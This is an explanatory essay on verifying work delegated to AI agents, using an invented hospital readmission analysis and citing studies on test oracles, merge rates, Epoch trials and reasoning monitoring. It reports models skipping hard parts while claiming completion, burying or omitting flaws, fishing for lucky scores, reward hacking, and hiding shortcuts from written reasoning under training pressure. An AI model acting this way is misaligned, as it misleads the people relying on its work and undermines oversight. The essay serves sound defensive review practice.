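# Checking delegated AI work when success and failure look alike

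## Why a result can look finished whether or not it is right

Delegated work is a task that someone gives to an AI system and gets back finished, without having watched most of the work. The system is usually an agent, a language model that runs programs, looks things up and takes many steps by itself before returning a result. The result may be software, a data analysis or a literature review. The recipient has to decide whether to rely on it, with little to go on except the result itself and whatever the agent wrote about it.

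How hard that decision is depends on the task. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) defines verifiability as the difficulty and cost of validating an outcome. It places mathematical proofs near the easy end and open-ended research near the hard end. Real jobs tend to contain both kinds of work. A reviewer can check that the code runs, the totals agree and the sources exist, but nobody can confirm the choice of method just by looking at it. The risk is that the reviewer finds the easy parts correct and assumes the hard parts are too.

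Part of the work is checkable if someone can quickly determine whether it is correct by running a test, using a tool or looking at it. According to *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), automatic checks are strongest when they check something with a fixed structure, such as database fields, test results, checksums or transaction receipts. A goal like making a document accurate generally can't be reduced to one such check.

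A load-bearing part is a step, assumption or claim whose failure would change the conclusion or the decision. The term comes from strategic planning. RAND's *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002) describes a method for finding the assumptions under an organisation's plans, including those its leaders have forgotten. According to a later essay, also titled *Assumption-Based Planning*, James Dewar, who worked on the method, came to call an assumption load-bearing if its negation would significantly change the plan. A load-bearing part may be easy or hard to check, and most of the difficulty in reviewing delegated work comes from those that are hard to check.

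### The hospital analysis

The example used throughout is invented. A hospital group runs a programme meant to keep discharged patients from being readmitted. It gives an AI agent 40,000 hospital records and asks whether the programme works. The agent returns code with passing tests, a set of tables, and a report recommending that the group expand the programme. The result depends on six parts.

| Part | What has to be right | Can a reviewer settle it quickly? |
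|---|---|---|
| Citations | The sources exist and support the sentences that cite them | Existence, yes; support takes some reading |
| Code arithmetic | The counts and rates follow from the records as the code treats them | Mostly, by recounting |
| Rule for excluding records | Leaving these records out does not tilt the result | No |
| Comparison group | Patients outside the programme were otherwise about as likely to return as those inside it | No |
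| Definition of readmission | It counts the returns to hospital that the decision is about | The wording, yes; its fitness, no |
| Agreement of prose with tables | The report claims what the tables show and nothing stronger | Yes, line by line |

Suppose healthier patients were more likely to join the programme. They would have come back less often anyway, so the tables would show a benefit even if the programme did nothing. The tables could also show a false benefit if the exclusion rule drops records with missing fields and the fields are missing mostly for the sickest patients in the programme, or if the definition counts only returns to the same hospital and programme patients more often go elsewhere. In each case the code still runs, the tests still pass and the prose still matches the tables. These are ordinary mistakes; deliberate sabotage by an AI system is out of scope.

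### From crisp to fuzzy

Checking the arithmetic and checking the comparison group differ in kind as well as effort. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) places tasks on a scale from crisp to fuzzy, a distinction it takes from a 2024 post by Leike in *Musings on the Alignment Problem*. A crisp task, such as proving a mathematical result, has clear evaluation criteria, so people can verify success and experts reliably agree on the correct answer. With a fuzzy task, it is harder to specify what makes an output good, and reasonable experts may disagree about it, as they do about what a research paper implies.

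As the LessWrong post *benchmarking real work* points out, a task can be fuzzy either because its goal is unclear or because it is hard to tell whether anyone has reached a clear goal. The hospital analysis has both problems. What should count as a readmission depends on what the hospital group cares about, which it may never have spelled out. The goal of the comparison group is clear enough, since it should show what would have happened to the programme's patients without the programme. But the data contain no record that would confirm whether the patients chosen for comparison show this.

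A fuzzy task can still be easy to review. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of deciding whether a picture contains a bus, which is hard to define but easy to judge. Review is less reliable for what they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, where human judgement about the output is systematically flawed. Adding reviewers helps when their errors are random, because the errors tend to cancel, but if the reviewers share a blind spot, a larger panel mostly adds confidence. Their historical example is the luminiferous aether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists widely supposed light to travel through. A whole field of competent people accepted it without good evidence, until the experiments of Michelson and Morley in 1887 and special relativity in 1905 forced them to give it up.

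How easy a task is to check also depends on who is judging. Bowkis and colleagues describe tasks that a domain expert can supervise easily but a layperson cannot. An epidemiologist might see within minutes that a study's comparison group is poor, while a hospital manager could read the same page repeatedly and find nothing wrong.

A job can also look better defined than it is. Bowkis and colleagues discuss automated red teaming, in which one AI system searches for bad behaviour in another. It looks like a well-defined technical job, but a person or an AI system has to choose which behaviours to look for, how to build the test setting, how to read each transcript and how to present the results. Similarly, "Compute the readmission rate" sounds like arithmetic, but the result depends on choosing the exclusion rule and the definition of readmission.

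### Why the outside shows nothing

Software testers faced a version of this problem long before language models. When a test runs a program on an input, something has to decide whether the output is correct, and testers call it the oracle. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) gives the example of a small function that checks whether a year is a leap year. Given 1900, the function returns "false", and judging that answer requires a source for the fact that 1900 was not a leap year. Such facts are easy to find for leap years, but for most real programs nobody has the right answers in advance, and working them out by hand takes a lot of work. This is the oracle problem. *On Testing Non-Testable Programs* (Weyuker, 1982) is an early treatment, and Patel and Hierons note that the field uses "non-testable" and "oracle problem" interchangeably. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic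 LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) explains that in the bad cases, nobody can judge an output without redoing the job that produced it. The hospital group is in that position, because no file contains the programme's true effect. A second analyst could estimate it from scratch, but the group delegated the work to avoid paying for that, and the second estimate might be wrong too.

Later events sometimes show whether a result was right, as when a bridge stands or a forecast fails. But Tomašev and colleagues observe that people may discover errors only long after they have marked a task complete. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) uses the phrase "shaky verification" for fields where the ability to make things has run ahead of the ability to check them. Its examples are thalidomide, which chemists could synthesise before biologists could verify its long-term side effects, and the debt securities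 that banks built before the crash of 2008. In both cases, people discovered the problem only after the harm was done. The hospital group may never learn whether its result was right. If it expands the programme, next year's readmissions will also depend on the flu season, staffing and many other factors, and nobody will see what would have happened without the expansion. Most fields repair errors of judgement through iteration, which Bowkis and colleagues observe works well in physics, where hypotheses are easy to test, and less well in psychology. Iteration depends on feedback, and the lack of it is also why they worry about safety assessments of AI systems.

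Even where a good check exists, the person who receives the work may be unable to carry it out. Tomašev and colleagues say that a delegator can inspect an outcome directly only with the capability, tools and authority to do so, and only if the outcome is transparent, available and not too complex. People often delegate because they lack the capability. *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions* (Ma, 2026) says the oracle problem is becoming more pressing partly because non-experts now rely on AI-written code that they cannot reliably validate. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites survey evidence that less experienced developers report both the largest productivity gains from coding agents and the most difficulty reviewing what the agents produce. If so, the people who gain most from delegating are also the worst placed to notice when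 it has gone wrong. Time is also scarce, and Wang and colleagues find that agents' code changes are consistently longer than the reference solutions to the same problems, so there is more to read for the same result.

A wrong result can also pass a check if the check shares the worker's mistaken assumption. If the agent misunderstands what counts as a readmission, it will write a function that counts the wrong thing, and then a test that confirms the wrong count. Mughal and Bilal call this kind of oracle, or standard for judging a result, implementation-derived. Because it is based on the existing code, it can catch later changes but not a bug that is already there. A test based on a written requirement can look identical to one based only on what the code happens to do. They suggest asking what one would point to in defending any verdict. Wang and colleagues argue that when an AI system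 writes both the code and the tests, the tests are no longer independent evidence, and the user also has to check whether the tests capture the intent.

*On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis, 2026) measured how often AI-written tests enforce a fault in the code instead of revealing it. The researchers planted small faults, such as a reversed comparison or an altered constant, in 145 past code changes from three open-source projects (SciPy, Qiskit and pandas). They kept only faults that the project's own tests missed and that some other test could catch. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, then wrote tests from the faulty code without seeing the correct version. Across about 16,400 faulty versions, between 8% and 17% of the tests, depending on the project, enforced the fault, meaning they passed on the faulty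 code and failed on the correct code. Only 2.4% to 4.8% revealed it. Most of the rest gave the same result on both versions. In one SciPy case, the planted fault made an ordinary call raise an error, and the generated test treated the error as the expected behaviour.

The faults were artificial and the model was small, so the exact percentages are weak evidence about other settings. A stronger model might well write more tests that reveal faults, but that would not help much with the usual tools, which keep a generated test only if it passes on the code at hand. Charoosaei and colleagues point out that these tools would have discarded the tests that revealed faults.

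### What a passed check is worth

Bayes' rule gives the size of the problem. Suppose a reviewer thinks, before checking, that there is a 70% chance the work is right, and that right work passes a certain check 95% of the time. The chance that the work is right, given that it passed, is

P(right | pass) = (0.70 × 0.95) / (0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × w)

where w is the chance that wrong work passes. Everything now turns on w. Imagine 1,000 pieces of such work, 700 right and 300 wrong. Of the right ones, 665 pass. If wrong work passes 80% of the time, 240 wrong ones pass too, and the right share among the passes is 665 out of 905, or about 73%. The check has moved the reviewer by roughly three points. If wrong work passes only 10% of the time, just 30 wrong ones get through, and the share is 665 out of 695, or about 96%.

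| Wrong work passes | Chance the work is right after a pass | After a fail |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 70% | 70% |
| 80% | 73% | 37% |
| 50% | 82% | 19% |
| 10% | 96% | 11% |

A check can mislead in two ways, which *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* calls the miss (wrong work passes) and the false alarm (right work fails). Misses matter far more to someone looking at a pass. If the check that passes 80% of wrong work had no false alarms, the chance that work that passes is right would rise only from 73% to about 74%.

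The top row of the table shows a check that correct and incorrect work pass equally often, so the result gives no evidence about whether the work is correct. Tests that a tool kept because they pass on the current code belong in this row when the aim is to find faults the code already has.

Running many weak checks helps less than it seems to. If wrong work passes each of ten checks 80% of the time, and the checks fail independently of one another, passing all ten raises the reviewer's confidence that the work is right from 70% to about 93%, which is still less than one good check achieves. Real checks are probably less independent than this. Ten tests built on the same definition of readmission will all pass or all fail with that definition, so together they provide about as much evidence as one test.

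The 70% is also a judgement. A reviewer who starts at 30% ends at about 34% after a pass on the weak check and 80% after a pass on the strong one. The value of w can also change for a given check. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, Ryan Greenblatt wrote in April 2026 that AI systems seemed to be improving faster at making outputs look good than at making them good, especially in domains that are hard to check. If so, an unchanged check that relies on appearances gets weaker with each generation of models.

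The value of w also depends on the error, so the same check can be strong against one error and weak against another. The hospital agent's test suite may be excellent at catching arithmetic slips. A wrong total would probably fail it, so a pass is good evidence that the totals are right. But the tests would pass just as often whichever patients the agent had picked for the comparison group, so for a badly chosen group the suite belongs in the top row of the table.

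## How AI work fails while its checks pass

People who have closely examined AI agents' work keep reporting the same few failures. An agent may skip the hard part of a task and report it finished, or write code that passes the tests without properly solving the problem. It may also mistake a fault in its own setup for a discovery, or disclose a problem where few readers will notice. The evidence ranges from one researcher's notes on his own work to a study with paid reviewers, and the models date from mid-2024 to late 2026, so the source and model matter when interpreting each finding.

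### Skipping the hard part

The fullest account of skipped work is in Greenblatt's April 2026 post for Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. In one case he asked Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, to restructure a program so that it would run asynchronously (working on other operations while one waits) and so that a user could interrupt it at various points. The model wrote a sensible plan that included testing. It then added asynchronous versions of most of the functions but left the program calling the old ones. It didn't build any of the interruption points or test anything. The existing tests passed because the code they covered had not changed.

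Those tests would have passed even if the model had done nothing. The model's summary described the result as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for backward compatibility, which sounds like a design decision. When Greenblatt asked directly whether it had carried out the change, it said it hadn't. He then told it to remove the old versions, and it again did only part of the job without mentioning the rest.

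Greenblatt found that Opus 4.5 fairly consistently left large, loosely specified tasks unfinished. It tended to skip parts that were trickier and where it wasn't immediately obvious whether the work had been done. Its reports often contained a long list of things it had done, sometimes with checkmarks, which implied that the job was complete without showing that it was. The next model, Opus 4.6, left work badly unfinished much less often. Greenblatt attributes most of the improvement to its larger context window, the amount of text a model can process at once, because the trouble usually started after a long stretch of work.

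Some omissions are harder to see because nobody asked for the missing part, so a reviewer who compares the answer with the question would find nothing wrong. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a tax benchmark from a company that sells training data to AI developers, includes a client who moved out of her condo in August 2024. She asks whether selling in October 2026 or January 2027 would be better for taxes. The agent correctly found that either date would satisfy the residence rule for a tax break on up to $250,000 of gains. It didn't mention that she would stop satisfying the rule around the end of August 2027, which matters a good deal if the sale is delayed.

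In the hospital analysis, the agent is most likely to skip a step when choosing the comparison group. It might plan to match patients on how ill they were, find the severity scores messy, and match on age and sex instead. It could then truthfully report that the comparison "adjusts for patient characteristics", and every table would still add up.

### Passing the tests and failing review

Greenblatt's cases show that a clean test run can mean very little, but not how often this happens. In March 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published a measurement for programming. It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 problems from real open-source projects. An agent writes a patch for each problem, and an automated grader runs tests on it. METR measured how many of the passing patches would meet the projects' own standards.

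It recruited four active maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a project's code. Two came from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest, three of the benchmark's twelve projects. They reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests (proposed code changes) without being told whether a person or a model had written each one. They said whether they would merge each request into the main code and, if not, why. The pull requests came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

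Maintainers are also inconsistent. To measure this, METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had actually merged, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by 68%, so a 34% merge rate would count as 50%. After this adjustment, merge rates averaged 24.2 percentage points below the automated scores (standard error 2.7), compared with 34.9 points before it. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests, even after allowing for their inconsistency.

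A failed test was much better evidence than a passed one. The maintainers also reviewed 31 patches that the grader had rejected, covering 27 problems, and found a valid patch among them for only one problem.

Some of the rejected patches failed to fix the reported problem or broke something else, but others worked and were verbose or ignored the project's conventions, so the gap doesn't measure how often the code was wrong. Someone who needs a script to run once can live with bad style. The reasons for rejection also varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than its predecessor, but the maintainers also flagged more of its passing patches for failing at the core of the task. The improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was mostly in code quality. Pickiness about style probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because the result was very similar when METR counted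 as acceptable any patch that a maintainer judged more than 80% of the way to mergeable.

The study may understate the models' ability. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise after a first review, and METR expects that better prompting would fix many of the problems. The study was lenient in other respects, since the maintainers were told to ignore missing tests. METR also found that merge rates improved 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but calls this weak evidence. The difference shrinks to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when the comparison includes only models that were the best of their time.

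### Mistaking a fault for a finding

The models METR studied all date from 2024 and 2025. For newer models, the closest evidence comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress and has been testing whether models can do its own staff's work. In the October round, six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and experiment design (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model got about the context a new employee would get, a workspace and a Google account, and had one attempt per task with no human help.

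*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a task that involved running a pilot experiment on other AI models. GPT-6 Astra, one of the two best performers, set too low a token budget, the limit on how much text a model may produce in a run, and 22% of the runs reached no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do.

Most ordinary checks would miss this mistake. The runs took place, 22% of them had no answer, and a table of the results would agree with the text. But the agent misinterpreted the number, and the quickest way to discover this is probably to open a few of the failed runs and see how they ended. The hospital analysis could go wrong in the same way. If the records stop on 31 December, patients discharged in mid-December have had only two weeks to be readmitted. If the programme grew during the year, more of its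 patients will be recent ones, and their readmission rate will look low because the data end too soon. An agent could count everything correctly and still report the difference as an effect of the programme.

The leading models in the October round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the rubric items that Epoch would apply to an employee. Hong and colleagues warn that this doesn't mean the models are 65% of the way to automation, because they may be meeting the easier items. The models did better on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis than on tasks that call for judgement. Every output would have gone back for revision if a person had submitted it. The one clear success was a basic chart-making task, which Epoch dropped from the test because Fable 5.1 now usually gets it right on the first try.

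In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on another round with those two models and four others. Again, none of the six met the employee standard, including the two that lead Epoch's own index of benchmark results. Epoch's tasks all come from one employer, so the percentages may not carry over to other work, and the kind of error is more informative than the score.

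A subtler version of the same failure is mistaking luck for progress. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch test in which Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a better way of training a language model. Neither came close to the human-written method that Epoch used for comparison. As they struggled, both reran nearly identical training runs, which gave them more chances to score well by luck. If the scores of identical runs vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten will average about 1.5 points above the method's true level, even if the method does nothing. An analyst who tries ten exclusion rules on the hospital records and reports the most favourable result gets a similar boost from chance.

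### Admitting problems quietly

The transcripts from that test show that both models recognised that the reruns would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described them as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (versions of a model saved during training). Its final write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and only for some of the measures. GPT-5.6 Sol's write-up left them out. Both models also described their methods at length but barely acknowledged the earlier work they had drawn on. Owen and Bye say the write-ups were not directly untrue but left out that the methods were unhelpful, already known, or both. They leave open how much of this was deliberate cheating and how much was confusion.

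Greenblatt saw much the same with Opus 4.5 and 4.6. A write-up might include a limitations section but word it so that a reader wouldn't realise the model had skipped part of the task or used an approach it knew did not work. In one case, he asked a model to merge several approaches and describe how they differed. One of the approaches got its good score by cheating. A careful reader could have worked this out from the summary, but the model did not flag it, and Greenblatt spent time tuning the merged version before he noticed. Such write-ups also partly misled other models working as reviewers.

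A model may also stay silent about a flaw until someone asks. Greenblatt had models build a set of multi-step reasoning questions, and the first version gave away an intermediate answer in the question. When he asked to see some of the data, the model showed him a well-formatted sample and mentioned no problem. When he asked whether there were any issues, it named the flaw immediately. He says he virtually never sees a model volunteer that it may have done part of a job badly.

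A report can disclose a limitation without making it prominent, which makes problems harder to catch for anyone who reviews the work by reading the report. The hospital agent could write, on page 14, that "severity data were incomplete for some patients". That gap could be minor or a reason to reject the recommendation, depending on how many patients it affects and which ones, and the report may omit those details.

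### How far to trust these observations

In his post, Greenblatt concludes from cases like these that current models are "misaligned" in a mundane sense, meaning that on tasks that are hard to check, they act as though they were trying to appear successful, sometimes at the expense of succeeding. He does not think this amounts to sabotage or a coherent hidden goal, and he has not seen Anthropic's models lie in a direct and obviously intentional way.

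Greenblatt's post rests mostly on his own use of Opus 4.5 and 4.6, with some impressions from other people, and is not a systematic count. He says his usage is unusual because he gives models very hard tasks, often outside ordinary software engineering, and leaves them to run for a long time in a system where agents manage other agents. On some sets of tasks he has seen cheating well over half the time, but he isn't sure how broadly that applies, and he expects far fewer problems when someone works closely with a model on routine programming. This is a good reason not to apply his impressions of frequency to everyday use, but it is a weaker objection for delegated work, where by definition the person did not watch most of the work being done.

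Another reply is that much of this is lack of ability. A system that can't tell a good comparison group from a bad one will confidently present the bad one, whether or not it tends to oversell. Greenblatt accepts that for many of his examples it is unclear which explanation is right. The best evidence for something beyond inability is that the models often named the problem as soon as he asked, so a failure to recognise it doesn't explain why they left it out of the report. The distinction matters to a reviewer because a direct question can bring out only the flaws that the model is able to recognise. One reader of the post argued that honest inability could be the more serious problem because the result looks good to the model as well as to the people checking it.

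Staff at AI companies tend to see the models more favourably. One employee who replied to the post did not dispute its particular claims but thought it left out some important good news. The employee said that current models do not scheme against their training or their overseers, do not strategically cover up mistakes, and generally admit to mistakes when asked. Greenblatt agreed that models generally admit to mistakes when asked, but was less sure that they do not strategically cover them up. The disagreement is mostly about how worried to be about AI in general. Neither side claimed that a reviewer could rely on a model's account of its own work without checking it.

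The companies' own figures help only partly. Anthropic publishes a system card with each model, which reports its tests of the model's abilities and behaviour. The card for Claude Mythos Preview, from spring 2026, describes it as the company's best-aligned model to date on essentially every dimension it could measure. Greenblatt points to a result in the same card that on tasks that were impossible to do properly, the model still engaged in reward hacking about 20% of the time, pursuing the score without doing the task, despite clear instructions not to cheat. Earlier models had similar rates. Impossible tasks are a useful test because any apparent success on them must be false. But few people knowingly delegate impossible tasks, so the 20% rate is weak evidence of how often a model falsely claims to have finished an ordinary one.

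In April 2026, Greenblatt estimated about a 70% chance that these problems would be greatly reduced within a year, and about a 45% chance that they would be virtually gone. Both forecasts concern tasks as hard for future models as his were for Opus 4.6. He was more confident that models would stop quitting early than that they would stop overselling. He thought similar behaviour would very likely persist on the tasks that are hardest to check, where experts disagree and checking may be little easier than doing the work. Epoch's findings from October, about halfway through that year, show that overselling had not disappeared from difficult research tasks, though they can't show whether it had become rarer.

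### Why training leaves the errors that reviewers miss

Greenblatt suspects that the main cause is how companies train models on hard-to-check tasks. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a grader (a person, a program or another model) scores the attempts, and training makes the better-scoring behaviour more likely. Training can therefore only discourage errors that the grader detects.

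A toy model illustrates how strong this effect could be. An AI produces analyses that can contain two errors, a slip in the arithmetic and a badly chosen comparison group. At the start, each error appears independently in 20% of the analyses. A human grader catches 90% of the arithmetic slips and 10% of the bad comparison groups, and approves only the analyses in which they find no error. The next version of the AI then makes each error as often as it appeared in the approved analyses, and the process repeats.

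| Rounds of training | Analyses with an arithmetic slip | Analyses with a bad comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 2.4% | 18.4% |
| 2 | 0.2% | 16.8% |
| 5 | almost none | 12.9% |

Both errors become rarer, so the analyses are better after five rounds than they were at the start. But the reviewer becomes much less useful. At the start, a reviewer with the same habits as the grader would have caught 50% of the errors. After five rounds, nearly all the remaining errors are bad comparison groups, and the same reviewer catches 10% of them. An error that the grader never noticed would still be in 20% of the analyses.

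The same process can also make reports less candid. Suppose that half of the analyses with a bad comparison group openly say so. If the grader approves 50% of the open ones and 90% of the silent ones, the share that is open about the flaw falls from 50% to about 5% after five rounds. This can happen without anyone intending it, as long as graders mark down a problem more often when the report points it out. Greenblatt similarly guesses that training rewarded models for skipping the parts of their work where they might visibly fail and for not mentioning it.

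Real training is more complicated than a filter, in some ways that may help. Models may learn to be careful on tasks with reliable grading and stay careful on tasks without it. Companies can also hire better graders, or learn from complaints that arrive weeks later. How much these help is uncertain. The cases above also don't show that training on approval causes the errors. Greenblatt and Epoch found errors roughly where the work is hardest to check, as we would expect if training on approval were the cause. But those parts are often also the hardest to do, so lack of ability would produce the same pattern.

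## Before handing over the task: what must come back with the result

A reviewer can get some kinds of evidence, such as logs, only by arranging for them before the agent starts. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, observes that in a large codebase neither the agent nor the reviewer inspects everything, so the evidence a reviewer needs is missing unless the surrounding system recorded it. Other preparations are less useful if made later. A manager who has already read that the programme works will struggle to judge impartially what result would have counted against it. If the agent overwrote an intermediate table, recovering it may require rerunning the whole job.

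### Fixing the standard in advance

Suppose the hospital group would expand the programme if it cut readmissions within 30 days by at least two percentage points. Before seeing any output, the group can also write down what would make it reject the analysis. It might reject it if the programme patients and the comparison patients differ in severity of illness by more than an agreed amount, if the exclusion rule removes a much larger share of one set of patients than of the other, or if some patients have less than 30 days of records after discharge. If a limit turns out to be badly chosen, the group can still change it, but a reader will see that the change came after the result.

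If the instructions leave a choice open, the agent will make it, sometimes for no good reason, and in the finished work that choice could pass for a considered decision. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) studied two open-source "AI scientist" systems, which take a research question through experiments to a finished paper. The systems were given an invented task, classifying sequences of coloured shapes by a hidden rule, and the instructions offered two equally valid measures of accuracy. When one measure was listed first, a system called Agent Laboratory reported only that one in all 20 runs. When the other was listed first, it reported both in 17 of 20. When it had to choose four datasets from a list of 20, it usually took the first four. The other system, The AI Scientist v2, drew 18% of its choices from the easiest datasets, but 47% when it could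 see the best previous score on each.

The group should therefore decide for itself how to define readmission, and word its other requirements so that someone can check by counting whether the agent met them. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) compared a deployed conversational agent's behaviour with its instructions. In one study, 72% of replies kept to a two-sentence limit and 98% of sessions had the scripted ending, but the agent did not follow instructions about its manner, such as not being overly agreeable. It also broke some countable rules. About 40% of its turns contained several questions despite an instruction to ask one at a time, but a breach like that is easy to find. Conversation differs greatly from data analysis, but for the same reason "report how many records each exclusion rule removed from each group" is a better instruction than "be careful with exclusions".

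An agent given the limits can also adjust its analysis to meet them, for instance by trying comparison groups until one gives a result within the limits. This is one reason to set aside some cases whose answers are known but hidden from the agent. Two clinicians could read 200 of the 40,000 records, chosen at random, and note whether each patient was readmitted under the agreed definition and whether the exclusion rule applies. They would store their answers where the agent cannot open them, for testing its work later. If they picked the cases after seeing the report, they would probably favour records that looked odd.

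Luo and colleagues knew the highest score to expect in some of their tests because they had flipped 20% or 30% of the labels at random. Even a method that had learned the true rule could score only about 80% or 70%. Four of The AI Scientist v2's 20 runs reported between 97% and 100%, which would look excellent to a reader who did not know the limit. The system had used only part of the dataset or made up a new one, rather than looking at the test data, and the finished paper sometimes left this out.

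The group has known answers for readmission status but not for the comparison group, so it also needs to see that part of the work before the agent builds on it. Tomašev and colleagues propose a rule they call contract-first decomposition: delegate a piece of work only if someone can verify its outcome precisely, and otherwise split it further. The hospital agent could stop once after applying the exclusions, and again after forming the comparison group but before calculating any readmission rates. Nobody has seen the results at the second stop, so neither the agent nor the group can favour a comparison because it makes the programme look good. If the output at a stop is not what the group expected, Weiss (2026) recommends in *Human-AI Collaboration* that it take the work back and reconsider how it set up the task. Even if each part is correct, the parts may not fit together, so someone still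 has to review the whole.

### Logs, code and abandoned attempts

A second experiment by Luo and colleagues is the best evidence for demanding more than a report. They looked for four flaws in projects by the two AI scientist systems: choosing datasets that make a method look good, letting test data leak into training, misusing accuracy measures, and running many experiments but reporting only those with the best test results. For each flaw, an AI classifier judged 200 projects, half of which had the flaw, so guessing would have been right half the time. It judged each project once from the paper alone and once from the paper, logs and code together.

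| Flaw | Correct verdicts, paper alone → with logs and code | Flawed projects flagged | Projects without the flaw flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark selection | 57.5% → 72.5% | 67% → 87% | 52% → 42% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% → 80.0% | 47% → 83% | 56% → 22% |
| Metric misuse | 49.0% → 73.5% | 42% → 76% | 44% → 29% |
| Selective reporting | 53.5% → 70.0% | 32% → 67% | 25% → 27% |
| All four | 51.4% → 74.0% | 47% → 78% | 44% → 30% |

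The false alarms matter because in practice most projects may not have a given flaw. Suppose one in ten does. At the overall rates, a project that the classifier flags from the paper alone has about a 10.5% chance of being flawed, so the flag is almost useless. Adding logs and code changes the chance to about 22% after a flag and 3% without one. That helps a good deal, but more than three-quarters of the flags would still be wrong.

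The gains for data leakage and metric misuse are harder to interpret. These flaws were rare or absent in the systems' own work, so the researchers inserted them by hand. For leakage, they changed the code and altered the logs to match. If the paper stayed the same, no reader could have found the flaw there. The experiment also added logs and code together, so we can't tell which helped more. A newer classifier might do better, and people reading long logs might do better or worse, but no checker can find information in a paper that the paper omits.

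Luo and colleagues tested for selective reporting by giving each system five finished experiments to choose from, then swapping the test scores so that the experiment with the worst training and validation results had the best test score. The AI Scientist v2 never chose that experiment before the swap, but chose it in 49% of trials afterwards. The resulting paper would describe one experiment with one good score, and only a list of the other attempts would show how the system chose it. So the hospital group should ask for every exclusion rule and comparison group that the agent tried, with the result of each, and check that list against the log.

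It should also ask for a list of departures from the instructions. In *MCAIR*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2026) collected cases in which an agent could not do what the user had asked, for example because it couldn't read a file, and then guessed or used a substitute source and reported success. They found 940 such reports among 3,210 runs of three small open models, but they had deliberately balanced the collection, so the proportion is a poor guide to how often this happens in ordinary use. They count a report as faithful if it clearly discloses the substitution. The hospital agent may have good reason to replace a messy severity score, but it should tell the group.

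Agents seem to supply this material when asked but rarely include it otherwise. In *Software Delegation Contracts*, Schmalbach (2026) gave two Claude models ten small programming tasks, either as an ordinary request or as a contract that set out the limits of the job and the evidence to return. None of the reports on ordinary requests stated known limitations, compared with 80% under the contract. The share that listed changed files with reasons rose from 7% to 93%. No report in either condition had a section on remaining risks, but all four reports did in a further set of runs that required one.

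All 64 runs passed the hidden tests, so the contract did not improve the work itself. It added 13% to the text the models processed and 38% to the running time, not counting the time a person spends writing the contract. The reviewers who rated the evidence as more complete were AI models from the same family. The figures also show only that the sections were present, and a limitations section can be vague or miss the main problem. It is more useful to ask how many records each limitation affects and which way it would push the result.

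### Why written reasoning is weaker evidence

An agent's log usually combines software's record of the commands that ran, the files the agent opened and the errors that came back with the reasoning the model wrote in between. In Jarmak's scheme for running agents, an agent's own report is enough to mark an attempt as ready for checking, but marking the work as complete requires independently observed evidence.

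A model's written reasoning can still reveal shortcuts, since models sometimes openly mention taking them, but training can change how often they do. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a run in which training put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. Terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent, and the share of shortcuts the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

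Signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%, so the model was not simply behaving better. In a comparable run after Google removed what it calls thought visibility, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests direct pressure on the reasoning caused the drop in mentions. It was a small run and not part of any production model, so the percentages may not apply to the models people use.

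Even at the end of that run, the model's reasoning mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts, so a mention is well worth following up. The lack of a mention is less informative. Suppose 20% of solutions take a shortcut and the rest never mention one. Among solutions whose reasoning mentions no shortcut, about 3% would still have taken one at the start of the run and about 8% at the end. A user usually can't tell what pressure a developer's training has put on a model's reasoning, so can't know which figure is closer for that model.

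Training can also encourage a model to report its own failures. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking trained to write a separate report on its own compliance. The training rewarded the report only for honesty, and an admission could not lower the main answer's score. In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess it 4.4% of the time on average.

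This was a small proof of concept, and a model without such training may disclose less. Almost all the misses came when the instructions were ambiguous or the model had not recognised its mistake. An agent that misunderstands the definition of readmission would therefore not list that error as a departure from the instructions. The report format is still worth copying. It lists every explicit and implicit instruction, records whether the answer met each one, and identifies the uncertain judgement calls.

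### The handover note

For the hospital analysis, one note can hold both the group's instructions and the list of what the agent must return. The last column matters because the agent's own account should not be the only source for anything software can record.

| Item | What the hospital group writes or asks for | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Does the programme reduce returns to any hospital within 30 days of discharge, by at least two percentage points? | The group, before the start |
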